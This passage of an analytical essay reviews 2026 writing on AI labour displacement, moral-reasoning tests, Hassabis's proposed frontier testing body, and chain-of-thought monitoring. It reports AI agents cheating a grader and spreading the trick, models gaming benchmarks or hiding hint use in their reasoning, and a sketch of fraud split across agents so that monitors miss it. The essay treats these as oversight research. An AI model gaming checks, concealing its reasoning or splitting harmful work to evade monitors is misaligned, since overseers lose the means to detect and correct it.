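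Raising the money is even harder for countries that lose jobs to AI but have no large AI companies to tax. Imas discussed this problem when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and the economist Phil Trammell about how to tax and redistribute wealth from AI and what developing countries should do.

Even a well-funded payment doesn't settle who owns the machines. In a comparison of plans for universal redistribution, Trammell and Ho point out that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survived, because a larger share of income might go to the owners of capital. A negative income tax gives people money to spend but no capital of their own. This matters for the agency Jacobs and Imas want to protect, because workers can strike, while people who live on a government payment have little to withhold if a later government cuts it.

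In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Gabriel (2026) reviewed research on wellbeing among the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. How people fare without paid work depends partly on whether they chose to leave it, whether they find its other benefits elsewhere, such as in volunteering, and how their society regards people without jobs. Strong safety nets also help. Giving money to someone who lost their job to AI would therefore meet one of their needs, but they might still be much less happy than a retiree with the same income.

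Industrial policy could fill some of that gap if it created worthwhile jobs, though governments have sometimes chosen the wrong industries to support. Lobbying would matter most in this part of the plan, because AI companies could receive some of the support.

### Can Krier and the planners both be right?

Krier's forecast can be reconciled with the plan for severe displacement. He thinks it is too early for policies designed to preserve jobs, but a negative income tax protects people's incomes instead, whatever happens to their work. It would cost relatively little if his forecast is right. The 10 to 20 years he predicts would also give governments time to set up the payments.

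Imas seems to hold both views himself. Mowshowitz names him and Krier as people who don't assume by default that AI will fully replace human labour, yet Imas helped write a plan that covers extreme disruption. These positions are compatible because people can prepare for an outcome without expecting it. Industrial policy is harder to reconcile with Krier's advice to wait, because governments have to choose which industries to support before they know which ones AI will change.

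In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) divides opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. Krier is partly in the excited camp because he thinks human wants will keep producing new tasks. He shares the patient camp's interest in slow adoption, but his timeline of 10 to 20 years is much shorter than theirs. Mowshowitz is closer to the alarmed, although he too thinks many people could stay employed for a decade or two.

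Tawil cites evidence for both sides. On 220 professional tasks, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than that of human professionals 83% of the time. But the best AI system matched the human standard on only 4.17% of freelance projects that would take a person several days. Both results date from March 2026 and understate what current models can do. Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others, but economists still dispute how much of this decline AI caused.

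Tawil recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and training. These should be useful whichever camp is right, so they amount to a least-regret strategy on a smaller scale. Participants in crisis games at the research organisation RAND were more worried. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that in nearly all of 26 games, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very fast. The games are evidence of what informed people fear and where they think existing safety nets would fail, but not of how likely such displacement is.

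Others question whether governments should treat the direction of AI development as fixed. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much research aims to replace workers and that developers could do more to build AI that helps workers. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) also wants AI that serves workers. He and thousands of economists and AI researchers have signed a statement urging policymakers and technology leaders to act.

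Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the possible responses into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Unger, Narayanan and Acemoglu want to steer, and a negative income tax is a buffer. The least-regret strategy has no brake. Anthropic includes one in its policy framework. If disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, it would support regulations and incentives to manage the pace at which firms displace workers, provided they applied to the whole field. Anthropic also sells AI, so commercial interest doesn't prevent a company from proposing a limit on deployment. Google DeepMind's researchers should explain whether they considered a brake and why it isn't part of their main recommendation.

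The Institute's later work could help governments judge when they need any of this. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that AI's economic effect depends as much on coordination, the ability of agents to work together, as on skill at individual tasks. This may be why the economy has changed so little while agents have improved so much. Most benchmarks don't yet measure coordination. Past a certain point, better coordination could also let firms grow far larger than they can today, because the difficulty of organising many people partly limits their size.

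Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. If he is right, a government that watches only the unemployment rate will react late, and unemployment benefits will miss people who keep their jobs but earn less. A negative income tax would automatically reach the poorest of them, but a professional earning $40,000 would still need some other form of support.

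## What does it argue about AI safety and preparing for AGI?

Much of AI safety depends on measuring the right thing early enough, because governments can be as late to notice a dangerous model as they can be to notice falling wages. Some of the newsletter's writing in 2026 deals with this measurement problem.

The monthly "Four Interesting AI Safety & Responsibility Papers" covers papers that its writers have seen people discussing, according to the introduction in Reletter, so it is more a guide to what the field is talking about than an argument of its own. The fifth edition's item on "messy" tasks concerns a weakness in testing. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and solutions that a computer can mark, while an actual job may come with a vague request, missing files and a client who changes their mind. A score on tidy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle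 messy ones, whether useful or harmful.

"AI for Criminals", an interview with Ardi Janjeva, begins with how criminals used earlier technologies. Fraudsters used the telegraph in the 19th century, drug dealers carried pagers in the 20th, and criminals moved to the dark web in the 21st. It would be surprising if they ignored AI, so the useful question is how much it adds to what they can already do. Telegraphs and pagers were ordinary products that stayed on sale while the police pursued people who misused them, which fits Beroshi's view that existing law covers most harmful uses of AI. But the precedent is limited because, unlike a pager, an AI agent can do part of the criminal's work, such as writing fraudulent emails.

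### Testing whether a model reasons morally

"Good Under the Hood?", from the same spring, is about moral reasoning in language models. It opens with the futurists who once imagined inventors putting moral rules into thinking machines. Developers instead train language models on huge amounts of text and then train them further to behave well. An inspector therefore has to give a model cases and judge its answers, and can't just open it up and read its rules.

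Julia Haas, who writes regularly for the newsletter, and her colleagues describe three obstacles to doing this well: imitation without understanding, the number of considerations that can matter at once, and moral pluralism.

A model may give a good answer only by imitating the many similar ones it has read. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues that show how this can mislead. On standard ethical cases from published datasets, GPT-4o scored higher than non-expert people on four of five measures. The researchers then used new cases in which irrelevant details surrounded the important facts and no loaded words pointed to them. Several models did significantly worse than people. Those models are old, and current ones may do better, but test designers still need to account for the way a word like "betrayal" points a model to the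 facts that matter. Harvard's Ash Center reported a related failure, in which models recognised moral dilemmas but resolved them inconsistently.

Thorough testing is laborious because there are so many considerations. Suppose someone asks a model whether to report a colleague who falsified a timesheet. The answer should depend on details such as how much money was involved, whether the colleague has done it before, and whether the hours were a pilot's rest hours, but not on the colleague's favourite football team. Just ten details that could each go either way produce 1,024 versions of the case. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes a more manageable approach, grading how a model reasons about a case instead of only its verdict. A model can therefore lose marks for overlooking something important even if it reaches a sensible conclusion.

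Pluralism is the hardest of the three to solve with better tests. Reasonable people disagree, both within and between cultures, about questions such as how much an adult owes an ageing parent. A test with one correct answer would penalise a model for respecting that disagreement, so the test has to accept a range of answers. Somebody has to decide what that range is, because a test that accepts any answer would be worthless, and a company that sells the model worldwide is not an obvious choice.

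Moral competence is therefore a poor choice for a legal pass mark, at least for now. Dangerous skills, such as finding flaws in software, are easier to test because a model either finds the flaw or doesn't. The best-known proposal from Google DeepMind's leadership is mainly about these skills.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, called on the United States to create a body to test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under a federal regulator's supervision.

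1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as frontier-class, wherever it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Weaker models, such as those from most startups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs where national security is involved. Tests of agents look for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. The body also checks for good practices, such as watermarks on AI-generated images.
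4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", the government can make passing them a condition of deployment in the US market.
5. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't train models to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Most of the money would come from industry, because top researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, with seats also for industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

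The timing had a lot to do with Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A standards body would protect the public, but it would also protect AI companies from surprises like this one, which Google has as much reason to fear as any other company.

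Still, Hassabis asks more of Google in this plan than Beroshi did in 2024, because the test he wants could keep Gemini off the American market. He also told Axios that the dangers would come from the big labs' closed models as well as from open ones, which partly answers the suspicion that a company with closed models wants to burden competitors that release open models.

### Would the tests work?

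The best reason to doubt Hassabis's plan comes from Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, though she was discussing outside evaluation in general. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before there is anything solid to verify.

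A calculation supports her argument. Suppose a model deceives its user in one task out of 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that it wouldn't deceive anyone in a test of 1,000 tasks. But if people gave it a million tasks a day, it would deceive them about 100 times daily. A model that can recognise when it is being tested is even harder to catch.

Hassabis's plan partly addresses this, since the tests become compulsory only after they have been shown to work, and keeping them secret would make them harder to game. But he doesn't explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, or on what evidence. If tests for loss of control take ten years to mature, they would stay voluntary until then. It would make sense to separate them from the tests for cyber and biological risks, which could become compulsory sooner.

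The details leave other gaps. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that shared its model the day before release would comply. The tests also take place shortly before release, when a lab may already have used the model internally for months. Hassabis names control of self-improving systems as a coming challenge, and a lab would presumably use such a system for its own research long before selling it. A rule for that risk would have to apply when a lab starts using a model, even if it never releases it.

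The moving threshold could also cause problems. Hassabis wants the body to update the benchmarks as capabilities improve. If that means raising the threshold, a new model could be exempt even though it is as good at finding software flaws as models that counted as frontier-class the year before. The body would need a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities alongside the moving one.

Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could exist in models that anyone can download, beyond any government's control. The plan's main penalty, exclusion from the US market, would do little to stop someone abroad from running a model they had already downloaded. He therefore hopes the American scheme will lead to international standards, and the plan depends heavily on that happening.

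Anthropic's Amodei prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. He and Hassabis both accept that the government should be able to keep a model off the market, and they differ mainly on who should hold the authority. An industry-funded body can pay the salaries that AI experts expect, but it depends on the companies it judges. The independent majority Hassabis proposes would reduce that problem, though how much depends on who appoints the members.

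The case for testing holds even if AGI is decades away, because the cybersecurity risks are already here. Some people will object to Hassabis's urgency. He thinks AGI is probably only a few years away and describes the present as "the foothills of the singularity", a phrase that has been widely debated, as The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* notes.

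### Reading what a model writes as it thinks

One good practice on Hassabis's list is for models to produce reasoning that people can read. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan make the full case for this in "The case for reasoning transparency". Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the DeepMind Institute's summary, Shah and Dragan argue that people can monitor this text for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to keep it readable.

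The idea has support well beyond Google. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Its co-authors included Dragan, Legg and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

It is fragile because nothing forces a model to reason in words. In September 2026 Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model repeat its internal calculations before it writes anything, so more of the work happens in numbers people can't read. If this makes models better or cheaper, a lab that sticks to readable text will lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a good argument for a rule that applies to all labs. Google would also benefit from a rule that hampered a competitor's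 technique, so it matters that researchers at other companies, including OpenAI, have endorsed the same concern.

Readable reasoning may also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by putting hints about the answer into questions. Models that used a hint often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Finding a plan to deceive in a model's reasoning is therefore much more informative than finding none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google co-founded, treats monitoring as one layer of defence among several. It wants developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and to publish the results.

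In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) also argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability. After an accident, a court will want to know why the system acted as it did, and a chain of thought is imperfect evidence but better than a list of numbers.

### What if AGI is a society of agents?

Bratton and colleagues suggest that if AGI arrives as many agents working together, a careful study of any one of them could miss the danger. Two of the three had already made this argument with James Evans of the University of Chicago in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They wrote that the old picture of the singularity, a single enormous mind improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong". They expect the growth in intelligence to be plural and social, like earlier leaps in evolution.

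The Institute essay argues that an agent that looks like one thing is really a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Much of a network's intelligence lies in its scaffold, meaning the rules and procedures that connect the parts, and a well-organised group can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter. Human organisations are comparable, since a hospital can do things that no doctor in it could do alone.

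An experiment at Google DeepMind shows why groups of AI agents need their own tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the lab gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed that the trick would spread or that agents would report it.

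Shah and Dragan's argument implies that the company training a model should keep the model's reasoning readable and check before release that people can monitor it. The argument of Bratton and colleagues leads to rules for whoever connects the agents, which could be a bank or a hospital that has never trained a model. That organization would need to limit what the agents may do, record what they tell each other, and be able to stop them all.

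Readable reasoning would help with both, but it isn't enough for a group of agents. For example, one agent could list a company's employees, another could draft friendly emails about a password change, and a third could send them. Each agent's reasoning might look innocent, and only someone who saw all three would recognise the fraud.

The society view also creates a problem for Hassabis's plan, which uses models' scores to determine what gets tested. If a good scaffold can make several ordinary models outperform a frontier model, a startup could build a frontier-level system using only models that are exempt from testing. The standards body would have to test systems as well as models, but it could not test every system that customers assemble after release.

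*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) raises a different objection, about responsibility. Bratton and colleagues suggest that performance in a network doesn't depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a group fills a given role. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts this for the quality of the work, but argues that a named executive must be responsible for the whole system, whoever or whatever fills the roles. His test for a company is whether it can name that executive today. A regulator could impose this modest requirement without settling what AGI is.

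### How close are these views to Google's?

Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, an overview of the company's AI policy positions, supports "clear industry-driven technical standards" and a "pro-innovation" agenda. It is much less specific than the essays and does not address some points.

| Question | The essays | Google's overview | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AGI? | A system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | They differ |
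| Who sets standards? | A federally supervised body with an independent majority (Axios) | Industry should drive technical standards | They partly agree |
| Should tests be compulsory? | Yes, once they work (Hassabis) | No stated position | Google is silent |
| Should labs ever slow down together? | Yes, if the danger requires it (Hassabis) | No stated position | Google is silent |
| Must reasoning be readable? | Developers should strive to keep it so (DeepMind Institute) | No stated position | Google is silent |
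| Do groups of agents need their own safeguards? | Yes (Bratton and colleagues) | Links to research on "distributional AGI safety" | They largely agree |

A system could meet Google's definition of AGI years before it met Hassabis's, so a commitment that took effect "at AGI" would start at different times under the two definitions. The lab itself used the looser one in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Rules tied to particular abilities would avoid the disagreement over what counts as AGI.

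The agreement about groups of agents is older than the Institute. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported that the lab's 2025 work on AGI safety already included "structural risks", where agents interact and cause harm although no single system is at fault. Google's overview describes agents as acting under people's supervision. One person can realistically supervise an agent booking a trip, but it is hard to see how they could supervise a hundred agents when a trick can spread in under half an hour.

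The leadership has gone further than the company on regulation and pace, though in remarks that don't commit Google to anything. Legg said in 2025 that AGI "can and should be regulated". According to Constantin, Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that Amodei's call to slow frontier releases without pausing them was "worth considering".

Owen Larter's podcast interview of June 2026 covered how companies like his form policy, the role of the Frontier Model Forum and the need to train more people for AI policy work, according to the summary from Frazier and Larter. Hassabis's framework, published six weeks later, is a good example of how that process works. He presented it as a personal manifesto, but he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He told Axios that the heads of the other major labs had agreed with it at a high level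 before it was published. That history makes the essay a form of lobbying, regardless of the disclaimer on the site that later republished it.
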